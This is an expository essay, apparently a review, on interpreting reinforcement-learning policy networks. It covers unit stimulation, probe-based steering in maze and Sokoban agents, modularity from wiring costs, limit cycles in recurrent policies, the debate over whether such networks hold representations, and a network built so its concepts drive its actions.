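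In step 4, $\rho = 1 - 2|p|/\pi$ sets the sign of the stimulation and part of its size, where $p$ is the average phase difference between the signals. $\rho$ is 1 when the signals rise and fall together, −1 when they move in opposition, and 0, meaning no stimulation, when they are a quarter of a cycle apart. This is awkward because Li and colleagues assume that a unit controls how fast the variable changes, and in a steady oscillation the rate of change runs a quarter of a cycle ahead of the variable.

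The main test was a simulated car. Its network, with two layers of 256 units, had learned to drive on 50 maps with light traffic. The researchers then gave it 20 new maps with heavier traffic and obstacles, and asked five licensed drivers to help in different ways:

| Who controls the car | Arrived safely | Collisions per episode | Steps of human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 75% | 3.37 | None |
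| Network, with a person stimulating units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.55 |
| Network, with a person taking the wheel at times | 92% | 0.32 | 30.58 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.57 |

These rates describe a person and a network together, so they don't show how often stimulating the "speed" unit changes the speed. But the drivers gave fewer than three steps of input per episode, and they could hardly have done so well if the units had unpredictable effects. The method also worked with a different learning algorithm (95 per cent) and with a six-layer network (90 per cent).

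A four-legged robot that could not sense obstacles covered an average distance of 6.55 on its own on an obstacle course, and 16.94 when people steered it by stimulating its units. A robot trained on the course with vision covered 18.64. Stimulating random units at the same strength would be a useful control, because step 3 always returns a best match, even when no unit matches well.

A two-legged robot trained only to move forward did a backflip when Li and colleagues stimulated units matched to its height, its pitch and the force at its knees. The robot did not need backflips in training, so "backflip" describes what an experimenter can make it do by stimulating these units, not what the units do when it walks.

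### Activity levels that never occur in training

Training adjusts a network to the activity its units produce. If an experimenter sets a unit's activity far outside its usual range, or holds it steady when it would normally vary, the rest of the network may respond in ways that have little to do with the unit's ordinary role.

A larger network, with 3.5 million parameters (weights and thresholds), steers a mouse through mazes toward cheese. In 2023, researchers examined a layer halfway through the network, made up of 128 channels. A channel is a grid of units that all respond to the same feature in different parts of the image. In 11 of the channels, the activity visibly followed the cheese. The researchers raised a single value in one of these channels to about 5.5, roughly nine times the 0.6 that cheese normally produces. The mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze, but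 did so reliably only for some places. Setting the same channel to zero weakened the mouse's pursuit of cheese only slightly, perhaps because the other ten channels carry similar information.

A gentler test replaces the channels' activity with activity that the network produces in another situation. The researchers copied the activity of the 11 channels from a different maze and measured the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's actions. It was 0.88 per cent if the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and 1.26 per cent if it was not. For 11 other channels, the changes were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. A different cheese position therefore increased the change only for the channels that seemed to track the cheese, and the increase was small.

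A later maze network had five convolutional layers instead of 15 and learned to collect coloured keys in a fixed order. With all the keys within reach, it went for the blue one first in 93 per cent of trials. When researchers added 4.8 to the activity of every unit in one layer, it went for the green key first in 94 per cent. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The researchers found that strongly negative activity marks places the agent still has to visit and fades as it collects the keys, so adding a constant may imitate a later stage of the game. This doesn't explain the red key, and they accept that the constant may not work through how the network normally chooses a target. Setting activity to zero in chosen regions gave better evidence, because zero is within the normal range. The agent avoided those regions in every trial.

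Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, met the same problem in a network of 1.29 million parameters. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The researchers trained probes to predict future moves from the network's activity, then shifted the activity in the direction that a probe associates with a different move. Adding a fixed amount made the player move at random, so they used the smallest change that would alter the probe's prediction:

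$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the activity, $p$ contains the probe's weights, and $\alpha$ is the score the new move has to reach. If $\alpha$ is 3, the formula raises a score $p\cdot h$ of 1 by 2, and it changes nothing if the score is already 4.

Even a small change could disturb the network, whether or not the probe's label is right. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies a Sokoban agent of the same type, therefore compares the trained probes with random probes scaled to produce changes of similar size. The trained probes redirected the player and the boxes more often than the random ones.

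### Predicting a move without controlling it

The Sokoban experiments also show how much prediction and control can differ. The table gives each probe's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The other columns show how often the agent did what the researchers tried to make it do. In the "best case", they tried every alternative and counted a success if any of them worked.

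| What the probe predicts | Accuracy (F1) | Steering, average | Steering, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4% | 43.7% | 77.8% |
| Direction the player will move | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box the player will push | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to receive a box | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the probe for the player's direction, but neither has much influence on the next move. Much of what a probe can decode from this network evidently does not control that move, at least along the direction the probe found.

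A low average can also hide an effect that appears only in some situations. Taufeeque and colleagues built a puzzle in which the player had two equally good paths to a single box. In this puzzle, changing the player's direction through the probe did determine which path it took. The network seems to rely mainly on its plans for the boxes, and to use its plan for the player when those plans allow more than one path.

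Steering through probes failed completely to change the goals of another agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Probes on the network's activity predicted well which item the agent would gather or craft next, but probes on the raw input did just as well, and adding the probes' directions to the activity did not redirect the agent. The researcher then trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and transferred the weights that had changed most into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. The researcher interpreted this as evidence of reflexes tied to particular goals, which can be partly redirected, and found no sign of long-range reasoning about goals. But because the transferred weights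 came from further training, the result is better evidence of how easily the agent can learn a new goal than of what its original activity stood for.

### Specific mistakes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the Sokoban network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that they did not need probes. They inspected all 96 channels in its three layers and classified 59 as "path channels", where high activity at a square means that a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction.

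To silence a channel, the researchers erased what it had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute its activity from the current image and the other channels. This kept the activity closer to levels that occur in training. Silencing the 59 path channels cut the proportion of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and silencing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. Because silencing more channels could do more damage regardless of their role, they also silenced 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the proportion by 41.3 per cent.

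They also set the channels to values that should produce a different move. This worked in 86.3 per cent of cases for the box channels and 53.2 per cent for the player channels, which have no influence while the player is pushing a box. The channels that pass the chosen move to the output were the most effective, at 99.7 per cent. This is to be expected, because changing those channels is almost the same as choosing the move directly. A high success rate therefore does not by itself show that a unit represents anything beyond the next action.

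An intervention is more informative when it causes an error that researchers would expect under only one label. In this network, negative activity appears to mark obstacles and spreads back along a planned path until the network abandons that path. In a 2026 presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues report that the agent ignored a wall when they removed the negative activity. General damage would be more likely to produce random moves than a plan that is sensible except for a wall in the way.

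Researchers could test the standing robot's four "now falling down!" units in a similar way. If these units help to counter a fall, silencing them should weaken the robot's recovery from a push but have little effect when it stands undisturbed. Raising their activity in a robot that is standing still to the levels recorded during a fall should also produce the torques that would correct a fall.

Even if both predictions came true, silencing and stimulating the unit could not show whether its activity means "the body is falling" or "straighten the knee". Each hidden unit in that network has one fixed weight to each joint, so its activity always pushes the three joints in the same proportions, whatever caused it. That activity can be read as an instruction to the joints as well as a report about the body.

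## When a role sits in one unit and when it spreads over many

A search for meaningful units can succeed only if a role, such as tracking height, is mostly concentrated in one unit. Reward alone does not favor this over spreading the role across many units. Whether it happens depends on other factors, including the shape of the nonlinearity, any penalties added to training, the variety of situations the agent meets and whether the role unfolds over time.

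### Why reward is indifferent

Reward depends on an agent's actions, so two networks that choose the same actions in every state earn the same reward, however they divide the computation among their hidden units. Such a pair is easy to construct if the units are linear, meaning that they output their weighted sums unchanged.

Suppose that one unit's activity $h_1$ is the body's height and another's activity $h_2$ is its forward lean, both measured from their averages. The hip torque is

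$$\tau = 10h_1 + 4h_2$$

Call this the separate network. A mixed network replaces the two units with

$$g_1 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad g_2 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

and changes the output weights to 4.24 and 9.90. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the coordinates of a point on a page, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the coordinates of the same point after the axes have turned by 45 degrees. The new output weights undo the turn.

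| Height, lean | Separate units | Mixed units | Torque in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2 | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.57 | 6.8 |
| 0.9, 0.2 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.49, 0.78 | 9.8 |
| 0.6, −0.3 | 0.60, −0.30 | 0.64, 0.21 | 4.8 |

The same trick works for any number of linear units. If $R$ is a rotation and $V$ contains the output weights, then

$$(VR^{\top})(Rh) = Vh$$

because $R^{\top}$ reverses $R$.

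The two networks look different when their units are examined one at a time. The separate network has a unit that correlates perfectly with height. If height and lean vary independently and by the same amount, each mixed unit correlates with height at 0.71, below the 0.95 threshold used for the standing robot. Ablation also gives different results. Silencing $h_1$ removes height from the torque and leaves 4 times the lean, while silencing $g_1$ leaves 7 times the height plus 7 times the lean. A probe that takes a weighted sum of both units would recover height perfectly from either network.

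### What breaks the tie

A nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so it matters which mixtures the units compute. Suppose the knee should straighten only when the body leans forward. A unit that sets negative sums to zero can do this alone by responding to $h_2$. If the two units respond to $g_1$ and $g_2$ instead, no weighted sum of their activities gives the same result. The nonlinearity therefore favours units that switch on where the action needs to change, and people may or may not have a word for that place. This effect can be weak. For small inputs the S-shaped function $\tanh$ is almost a straight line ($\tanh 0.2$ is 0.197), so a layer whose units stay in that range can mix roles almost as freely as a linear one.

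A cost on activity can break the tie as well, but it has to be the right kind of cost. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squared activities, so a penalty on squares has no preference. A penalty on absolute values does. When height is 0.9 and lean is 0, the absolute activities add up to 0.9 in the separate network and 1.27 in the mixed one. When both are 0.5, the totals are 1.0 and 0.71, and the mixed network is cheaper. Such a cost favours a height unit if height and lean tend to change one at a time, and a unit for the combination if they tend to change together. (The agent that Clay and colleagues trained by curiosity had sparse activity without any such cost.)

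Penalties on connection size work in much the same way. If the hip depends only on height and the knee only on lean, the separate network can use two output connections of size 1, for a total of 2. The mixed network needs four of size 0.71, for a total of 2.83. A penalty on total size therefore favors the separate network, but a penalty on squared size favors neither, because the squares add up to 2 in both.

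### A cost on long connections

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a wiring cost on an agent that crosses a four-by-four grid to reach a goal while three balls move around at random. The policy network receives the coordinates of the goal and the balls relative to the agent. It has two hidden layers of 64 units and chooses between moving up, down, left and right. The researchers gave every unit a position in a plane and added this penalty to training:

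$$L = \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between units $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At regular intervals the program also swapped the positions of units within a layer if this lowered the total.

As $\lambda$ increased, the network separated into two modules, one for moving left and right and the other for moving up and down. They continued to share information only through the first layer of weights. The modules were clear only when the researchers combined the distance penalty with the swapping. A plain penalty on absolute weights was not enough in this network, although the two-unit example suggests it might be.

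They measured the separation with a modularity score, which is high when connections are concentrated within groups. Over ten runs, the average score rose from 0.12 without the penalty to about 0.53 at the strength where modules began to appear reliably. The agents' average return fell as modularity rose. It was 13.7 per cent lower at the penalty strength where modules first appeared in some runs, and 20.6 per cent lower at the strength where they appeared consistently.

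Soligo and colleagues then disabled each module in one network by setting all its weights and biases to −5, and ran 1,000 attempts:

| Network | Up or down | Left or right | Moves that ended in failure | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 48% | 51% | 9–11% | 0.688 |
| Left–right module disabled | 100% | 0% | 8% | 0.151 |
| Up–down module disabled | 0% | 100% | 8% | 0.176 |

The missing moves are weak evidence about what a module computes, because large negative weights and biases next to an output may just suppress it. The 8 per cent failure rate is more interesting, and the researchers concluded from it that the remaining module could still choose well between its two moves. A comparison with an agent that moves up and down at random would show how much that rate depends on skill.

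In this network, the role "choose between left and right" belongs to a group of units. A search for single units could find several that track horizontal position but miss that they work together. The method for finding groups is also biased, because the procedure that matched the visible modules splits the network in two by design. Another procedure, which does not fix the number of groups in advance, divided the two modules further.

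### Removing connections or removing units

Two ways of making a network smaller had different effects in a study of foraging. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. An agent sees only the 9-by-11 area around it. It has to sleep, avoid predators, and find water to drink and cows to eat. Each new life starts in a new arena. The agent earns the full reward of 0.5 per step only when its health, food, water and energy are all more than half full.

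The standard agent had a recurrent layer of 512 units and about 6.5 million parameters. Partway through training, the researchers removed the weakest connections until 90 per cent were gone. The pruned agents performed about as well as the intact ones, and a probe could read their position from the recurrent layer somewhat more accurately. Cutting the layer to 64 units, which left 550,000 parameters, clearly reduced performance. A 128-unit network also did worse when pruned.

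If the pruning applied to the whole network, the pruned 512-unit agent kept about 650,000 parameters, not many more than the 64-unit agent, so the number of parameters would explain little of the difference between them. Many units with few connections each seem to have suited this task better than few units with many connections, so the smallest network may not be the most readable.

The position code came from an extra training objective, not from reward. The researchers added an output that reported the agent's position relative to its starting point, and trained it on the true position. Without this objective, the probe did no better than chance. A later summary with the same title, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), describes the objective as the only modification made specifically for this task. The objective also improved performance in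 the largest arenas, so knowing its position was useful to the agent, but reward alone had not produced a code the probe could read.

The extra objective trained the agent to report position relative to the starting point, which also helps to explain why the probe could read position in that form but not relative to the agent's own body. The team, however, compared this result with the way insects keep their bearings.

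With the objective in place, the probe also predicted the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead better than a baseline that assumed an average distance travelled. The researchers took this as a sign of planning. But an agent walking steadily east will probably be further east in 50 steps, so a baseline that used its current position and heading would be a harder test.

These results don't show that single units track position. The probe was a weighted sum of all 512 activities, fitted by ridge regression, which penalises large weights and therefore spreads them over units that behave alike. If two units have identical activity, each gets half the weight, and neither looks important. The units that helped to predict past and future positions overlapped, but less at longer intervals, and they were more clearly separated in pruned networks. Pruning may therefore have helped to sort information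 into groups of units without giving any single unit a distinct role. According to the 2026 summary, the team also fitted models of single neurons' activity at different positions, which is a more direct way to find out how many neurons help to track position.

### Does variety make features readable?

In 2020, researchers proposed a different explanation for readable features, based on the situations the agent trained in. They had trained a network to play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. In one of the network's five convolutional layers, they found features that responded to coins, buzzsaws, enemies and other objects. Each feature was a combination of channels but consisted mostly of a single one.

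"Understanding RL Vision" proposes the "diversity hypothesis" that readable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the readable features picked out objects. The reasoning is that a network trained on a few game levels can memorise them, perhaps by using background details, while one that keeps meeting new levels needs features that still work there.

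To test this, the researchers trained networks on seven different numbers of levels, with two networks for each number. Two of the researchers then judged eight features at a time, without being told how many levels the network had trained on. The values in the table are averages over the two networks, and those in the last column are also averaged over the two judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged readable |
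|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is strong, but the judgements were noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one judge found 52.5 per cent of the features readable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers admitted that they could sometimes guess the number of levels from the graphs and had stopped judging once the trend seemed clear. They called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The experiment also can't separate variety from success on new levels, because the two rose together.

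Their own attempt to add lower-level variety was less encouraging. They retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, hoping that a standard technique would then produce recognisable pictures of what its units respond to, but this made no noticeable difference.

Two of the later studies bear on the "if" half of the hypothesis because variety was not enough in either, although neither study varied the amount of diversity. The foraging agents were placed in a new arena each time and position was useful to them, but linear probes could not read it until the researchers trained for it directly. The grid agent also started from random layouts, but its modules appeared only with the wiring penalty. A defender could reply that the hypothesis describes a tendency, and that a linear probe or a modularity score may miss a readable feature.

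The standing robot trained on a single movement and still had units that followed its height. This may not contradict the "only if" half of the hypothesis, because height was easy to obtain from the robot's joint angles and an untrained unit might have followed it too. The hypothesis allows for such units but predicts that they would stop following height in postures the robot had never practised.

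Even an easily interpreted CoinRun feature accounted for only part of the network's ability to detect buzzsaws. When the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw feature, the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, with little change in other failures. When they left the network unedited but made the buzzsaws invisible, the share was 32.20 per cent, so the edited network must still have been detecting many buzzsaws by other means. A buzzsaw unit is therefore not necessarily the only one, and it may not carry all the network's information about buzzsaws.

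### Cycles that no single unit can mark

So far the role has been something a network could compute at one moment, but walking repeats, and a single unit is badly suited to marking where in the cycle the body is. If a unit's activity rises and falls once per stride, it takes nearly every value twice, once rising and once falling. A second unit that peaks a quarter of a stride later resolves the ambiguity. Plotted against each other, the two activities trace a circle, and the angle around it gives the body's position in the stride. Rotating the circle changes both units' activity but loses no information, so the argument about linear units applies here too.

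Rush, Jayaram and Humbert (2023), in *From Data-Fitting to Discovery*, found such a loop in a simulated four-legged robot trained by reinforcement learning. They recorded the 128 memory cells of its recurrent layer while the robot walked. Plotted in three dimensions, the activity followed a smooth, roughly elliptical path once per stride. They tested seven forward speeds from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second, and the loop kept its shape but grew larger as speed increased. The angle around the loop therefore carried the phase of the stride, and the loop's size carried information about speed.

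They also measured "tangling", which compares the state $x_t$ with every other state $x_{t'}$ in the recording:

$$Q(t) = \max_{t'} \frac{\lVert \dot x_t - \dot x_{t'}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_t - x_{t'}\rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\dot x$ is the rate of change of the state, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $Q$ is high when two nearly identical states are about to move in different directions. A little noise could then switch a recurrent network from one path to the other. The activity of the recurrent cells was less tangled than the robot's 12 torques, which traced something like a figure of eight. Neuroscientists had found the same contrast in monkeys, where activity in motor cortex was less tangled than activity in the muscles.

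When the researchers pushed the robot, its recurrent activity left the loop and returned within one or two strides. A loop that attracts nearby states is called a stable limit cycle. But the network was receiving joint angles throughout, so its activity might have returned because the legs had recovered their gait. Disturbing the memory cells without touching the body would be a better test of whether the network contributes to the recovery.

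### Routes through a maze

Two studies of maze-solving agents run that test. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) describes an agent that sees only the three-by-three area around it in a random ten-by-ten maze. Its recurrent layer has 128 units. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, the program returns it to the start without resetting its hidden activity, so it can use what it has learned about the maze. The agent reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes. After a few attempts it repeated nearly the same route each time, and its hidden activity settled into a loop.

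Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, found such loops in three kinds of recurrent network, trained on mazes and several video games with either policy gradients or an evolutionary method. They started pairs of runs from almost identical states and measured how the gap between them changed. The gap tended to shrink in trained networks and grew in random ones. In two games with many moving enemies or fish, however, the activity could take much longer to settle after a disturbance.

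A loop by itself is unsurprising when an agent repeats a route. The agent receives the same observations over and over, and Li and colleagues prove that any network in which nearby states converge will settle into a cycle when its input is periodic. They therefore fed a trained network a fixed series of observations from a successful route, starting it from 100,000 random states. Many runs ended in stable loops that produced the wrong actions and would have broken down in a real maze. The researchers kept only the loops whose actions would have led to those same observations for further analysis.

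They then asked whether similar routes have similar loops. They turned each route into a small image that is bright along the path and fades with distance from it, and represented each loop by the average of its hidden states. Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of the hidden units and a weighted sum of the pixels that correlate as strongly as possible:

$$\rho = \max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(u\cdot x,\ v\cdot y)$$

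where $x$ is the hidden activity, $y$ is the image, and $u$ and $v$ contain the weights. The analysis then looks for further pairs that are unrelated to the earlier ones. In every setting, the first ten pairs all had correlations above 0.7.

For comparison, the researchers made random hidden states and adjusted them to produce the same actions as the trained agent. The correlations for these states collapsed after about three pairs. This rules out matching actions as a sufficient explanation, but an untrained network that receives the same observations would be a stricter test. Such a network might retain much information about the route without having learned anything, although it would probably scramble some of that information because it tends to amplify small differences.

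The strongest evidence comes from changing the hidden activity in the maze agent that had learned by the evolutionary method. Starting with no memory of a maze, it most often needed about 250 steps to settle on a good route. The researchers then started it with a hidden state taken from a loop it had already settled into:

| Hidden state at the start | Most common time to settle |
|---|---|
| No memory | About 250 steps |
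| Complete state from a settled loop | About 50 steps |
| Aligned dimensions kept, the rest randomised | About 50 steps |
| Aligned dimensions randomised, the rest kept | About 250 steps |

The "aligned dimensions" are the weighted sums of units that correlated best with the shape of the route. Randomising them removed the whole advantage of the borrowed memory, while randomising everything else did no visible harm. In Li and Liu's histograms, the disturbed agent has to explore the maze again as if it were new. This is milder than the damage they report in their introduction, where they write that disturbing these dimensions doubled path length and halved success.

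Each aligned dimension combines many units, so searching or silencing the 128 units one at a time could easily miss it. Both tests would still be worth doing, because the studies don't show that the role is absent from single units. It is less clear that the evidence favours patterns over time. Averaging each loop into a single point discards the order of its states, so the alignment concerns a pattern over units that lasts for the whole route. The changes over time matter for keeping the agent on its route, but the information about which route it is on may be available at any moment.

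### Phases of a run

The phases of the half-cheetah's run depend on their order. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* grouped 5,000 recorded body states by similarity, using ten groups because that number made the next group easiest to predict. Nine of the groups each had one usual successor. The cheetah flies with its legs extended, lands on its front leg, pulls its rear leg in, leans back and takes off again.

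The remaining group is the second take-off. From there the body went straight back to the start of the cycle 276 times and into a longer cycle with an extra landing 244 times. The longer cycle tended to follow when the body was leaning further back. In a simplified model of the network's actions, the body's pitching speed also influenced the torques more before the longer cycle. An analysis of the whole run might not show this, because pitching speed mattered much less in other phases.

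The same method failed to find consistent phases in a four-legged and a two-legged walker. Yasui and colleagues revised it to group each state together with the action, the next state and the next action, and to favour groups that the body leaves quickly for one particular next group. Their score for regular transitions rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for the four-legged body and from 0.78 to 0.85 for the half-cheetah, but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for the two-legged walker. Part of the improvement comes from the revised method using this score to choose the number of groups and including the next state in what it groups. The two-legged walker's score may also be low because its phases are long, since the score drops when the body stays in one phase for many steps.

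Researchers could record all 512 hidden units in the half-cheetah's policy network and check whether any is active in only one of these phases. If none is, the network could still distinguish the phases by combinations of units. Four on-off units, for example, have 16 possible patterns, which is enough to give each of ten phases its own pattern without any unit being active in just one phase.

### Is there anything left to represent?

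From the 1990s onward, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer took the case for dynamics much further by evolving simulated agents with very small recurrent networks and analysing them as physical systems that change over time. In a 2003 study, an agent moved sideways beneath falling objects and had to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It scanned each object by moving back and forth, so its sensor readings depended on its own movements as much as on the object's shape. Beer explained its choices by how the network, body and object changed together. He doubted that calling some internal state a representation of "circle" would add anything to that explanation.

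If he is right, searching for a circle unit is a mistake, and searching for a circle pattern may be too. The behaviour would belong to the whole loop, and the part inside the network would have no meaning by itself.

Marco Mirolli replied in 2012 using Beer's own approach. He evolved similar agents for simple categorisation tasks and asked whether their internal states "stand in" for something. He found no representations in his first experiment, but agents with no internal state could also do well at that task, so it was a poor test for them. He then changed the task to make more demands on internal states, and the new agents' states did qualify as representations. Mirolli concluded that dynamical explanations and talk of representation are compatible.

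Mirolli's reply is convincing within limits. An equation that describes how a state changes doesn't settle whether that state stands in for anything, just as a description of how a bimetallic strip bends doesn't settle whether the bend stands for temperature. His two experiments also agree with Marstaller and colleagues' measure, which is zero for any network without memory. But his result depends on defining representation as "standing in", and Beer's followers could accept the experiments and still say that the word "representation" adds nothing to the explanation.

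The maze agent supports Mirolli's side. It can see only the squares next to it, yet after its hidden state is replaced with a borrowed one, it heads almost directly for a goal it hasn't seen since the swap. Something in the borrowed state, spread over many units, seems to stand in for the rest of the maze. Researchers could test this by giving the agent a state from a different maze. If the state holds a route, the agent should start along the correct route for that other maze. If the state only makes the agent more decisive, its first moves should be unrelated to that maze.

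## A network built so that its concepts drive its own actions

Tamosiunaite and colleagues first decided what a concept has to do for an agent, then built a small network that does a simple version of it. Mirolli, by contrast, evolved his agents first and then asked whether their internal states represented anything. Tamosiunaite and colleagues released their study in 2021 and published the journal version in 2023.

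### Three requirements for a concept

Tamosiunaite and colleagues distinguish concepts from categories, which are clusters of similar things. A program could sort colour samples so that similar shades lie side by side, but sorting alone doesn't determine which shades count as red. For a cluster to become a concept, they add three requirements:

- Closure is a boundary between what belongs and what doesn't, so that this is red and that is not.
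- Relations connect the concept to other concepts. Red, for example, is the colour at the top of a traffic light, above yellow and green.
- Externalisation means that the concept produces behaviour, which others or the agent itself can observe.

Externalisation comes in degrees. On this account, a child of about three has a partly externalised concept of red, because the child can hand over the red pencil when asked for it but can't yet answer a question about its colour. Tamosiunaite and colleagues aimed only for a network that could act on its concepts, not one that could answer questions about them.

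The standing robot's height units affected its movements, but they would not count as concepts here. Their activity increased smoothly as the body rose, with no boundary between "high" and "not high".

### From a picture to a signal to run

The agent's world is a series of computer-drawn pictures, each 100 pixels square and showing one circle, square or triangle. The shape is yellow, magenta or cyan, and big, medium or small. The agent should run from big shapes. In the training pictures, 288 yellow shapes extend into a strip along the left edge, and 246 of these are big, so the agent would benefit from learning that a yellow shape on the left is probably big. Tamosiunaite and colleagues compare this to glimpsing something yellow at a water hole and running before the whole tiger comes into view.

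The network processes a picture as follows:

1. An image network with six convolutional layers analyses the picture, and its last three layers pass on the activity of 4,416 neurons.
2. Three pools of 300 neurons, called Big, Yellow and Left, respond to their respective features. If the activities in the Big pool add up to more than 20, the network produces the signal "run".
3. Each pool feeds a chain of three more pools of 300, which sharpen its signal by moving activity toward 0 or 1. This provides the closure.
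4. Another pool becomes active when the shape is both yellow and on the left, and a further pool sharpens the result.
5. The last Big pool receives the sharpened Big signal on one branch of each neuron and the yellow-and-left signal on another. Each neuron passes on the larger of the two.
6. The last Big pool sends its activity back to the image layers, where each neuron again passes on the larger of two signals, one from the picture and one from the feedback. This activity travels forward to the first Big pool and can trigger "run".

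The first Big pool learns by reflex avoidance. The agent has a built-in reflex to run when a shape looms over it. A big shape is visible slightly before it looms, so the agent can learn to run at the sight of it. The weight $w$ of a connection that carries activity $u$ changes only after a mistake:

$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w + 80\,u & \text{if the agent should have run but did not} \\ w - 34\,u & \text{if the agent ran but should not have} \end{cases}$$

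All later connections learn by association, and most of them simply get stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. The connections that bring the yellow-and-left signal to the last Big pool can also get weaker:

$$\Delta w = \mu\,(u-\bar u)\,\mathrm{sign}(v-\bar v) \quad \text{when } u > \bar u$$

Here $\mu$ is the learning rate, $v$ is the receiving neuron's output, and the bars mark recent averages. When a strong yellow-and-left signal arrives, the weight rises if the neuron's output is above average and falls if it is below. In one pass through the training pictures, the signal arrives 246 times with a big shape and 42 times with a smaller one, so the increases should easily exceed the decreases.

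### Running from shapes that aren't big

For the main test, the researchers used 600 new pictures of small and medium yellow shapes on the left. The agent failed to run from about 88 per cent of them without the feedback and 14.27 per cent with it. On 2,700 ordinary pictures, which contained no such shapes, the error rate rose from close to zero to 2.23 per cent.

A "failure" here means not running from a shape that isn't big. Before the feedback, the first Big pool mostly classified the size of these shapes correctly. The researchers count running as correct because, in their story, the small yellow shape is a big one partly out of sight. But nothing in the pictures is hidden, and the looming signal that trained the first Big pool accompanied only big shapes. Judged by that signal, the feedback replaces mostly correct behaviour with mostly false alarms.

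The researchers also compared the feedback with the activity that pictures of each size cause in the image layers:

| Size of shape | Correlation with average activity | Correlation picture by picture |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Small | 0.08 | 0.06 |

This is the evidence that the feedback recreates activity "as if" a big shape were present. However, the value of 0.96 follows largely from the learning rule. Connections from the last Big pool to the image layers strengthen when both ends are active, so they come to store roughly the average pattern for big shapes. Since the pool is usually almost entirely on or off, it can send back little more than this one pattern. The feedback therefore recreates what big shapes have in common, without the details of any particular circle or triangle.

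To see how much the sharpening matters, the researchers tested smaller versions of the network, with the yellow-and-left pool and the feedback connected to earlier pools in each chain. They call this an ablation study, though they removed whole stages from the design instead of silencing neurons in a finished network.

| Pools in each chain | Errors on ordinary pictures | Failures to run from smaller yellow shapes on the left |
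|---|---|---|
| First pool only | 14.00% | 65.48% |
| One sharpening pool added | 11.65% | 16.16% |
| Two added | 4.73% | 15.50% |
| Three added (full network) | 2.23% | 14.27% |

A single sharpening pool is enough for the rule to take effect. The other two hardly change how often the agent applies it, but they prevent most of the errors on ordinary pictures. Without them, a weak, mistaken signal can travel around the loop and make the agent run. Closure therefore has a practical effect in this network as well as satisfying a definition.

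### More exceptions, and a rule that isn't there

The 42 smaller yellow shapes were exceptions to the rule and made up 15 per cent of the yellow shapes on the left in training. When the researchers raised this share, the agent at first ran from more of the test shapes, even though each exception weakens the rule. This happened because the agent can't apply the rule to a shape it doesn't register as yellow, and the Yellow pool is poor at recognising small yellow shapes on the left if few appeared in training. Adding exceptions improves its recognition. Running declined once exceptions passed 33 per cent. At 50 per cent, a yellow shape on the left is as likely to be smaller as big, so there is no rule to learn.

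At 42 per cent, the 50 training runs fell into two groups. Some networks still followed the rule and ran from most of the test shapes, and others did not. The learning rule may explain this, because a neuron in the last Big pool uses its combined output to adjust both of its branches. Once the yellow-and-left branch can activate the neuron by itself, even a small yellow shape raises the output, which strengthens the branch further. A network that reaches this point early in training could therefore keep the rule, while another with the same share of exceptions might never learn it.

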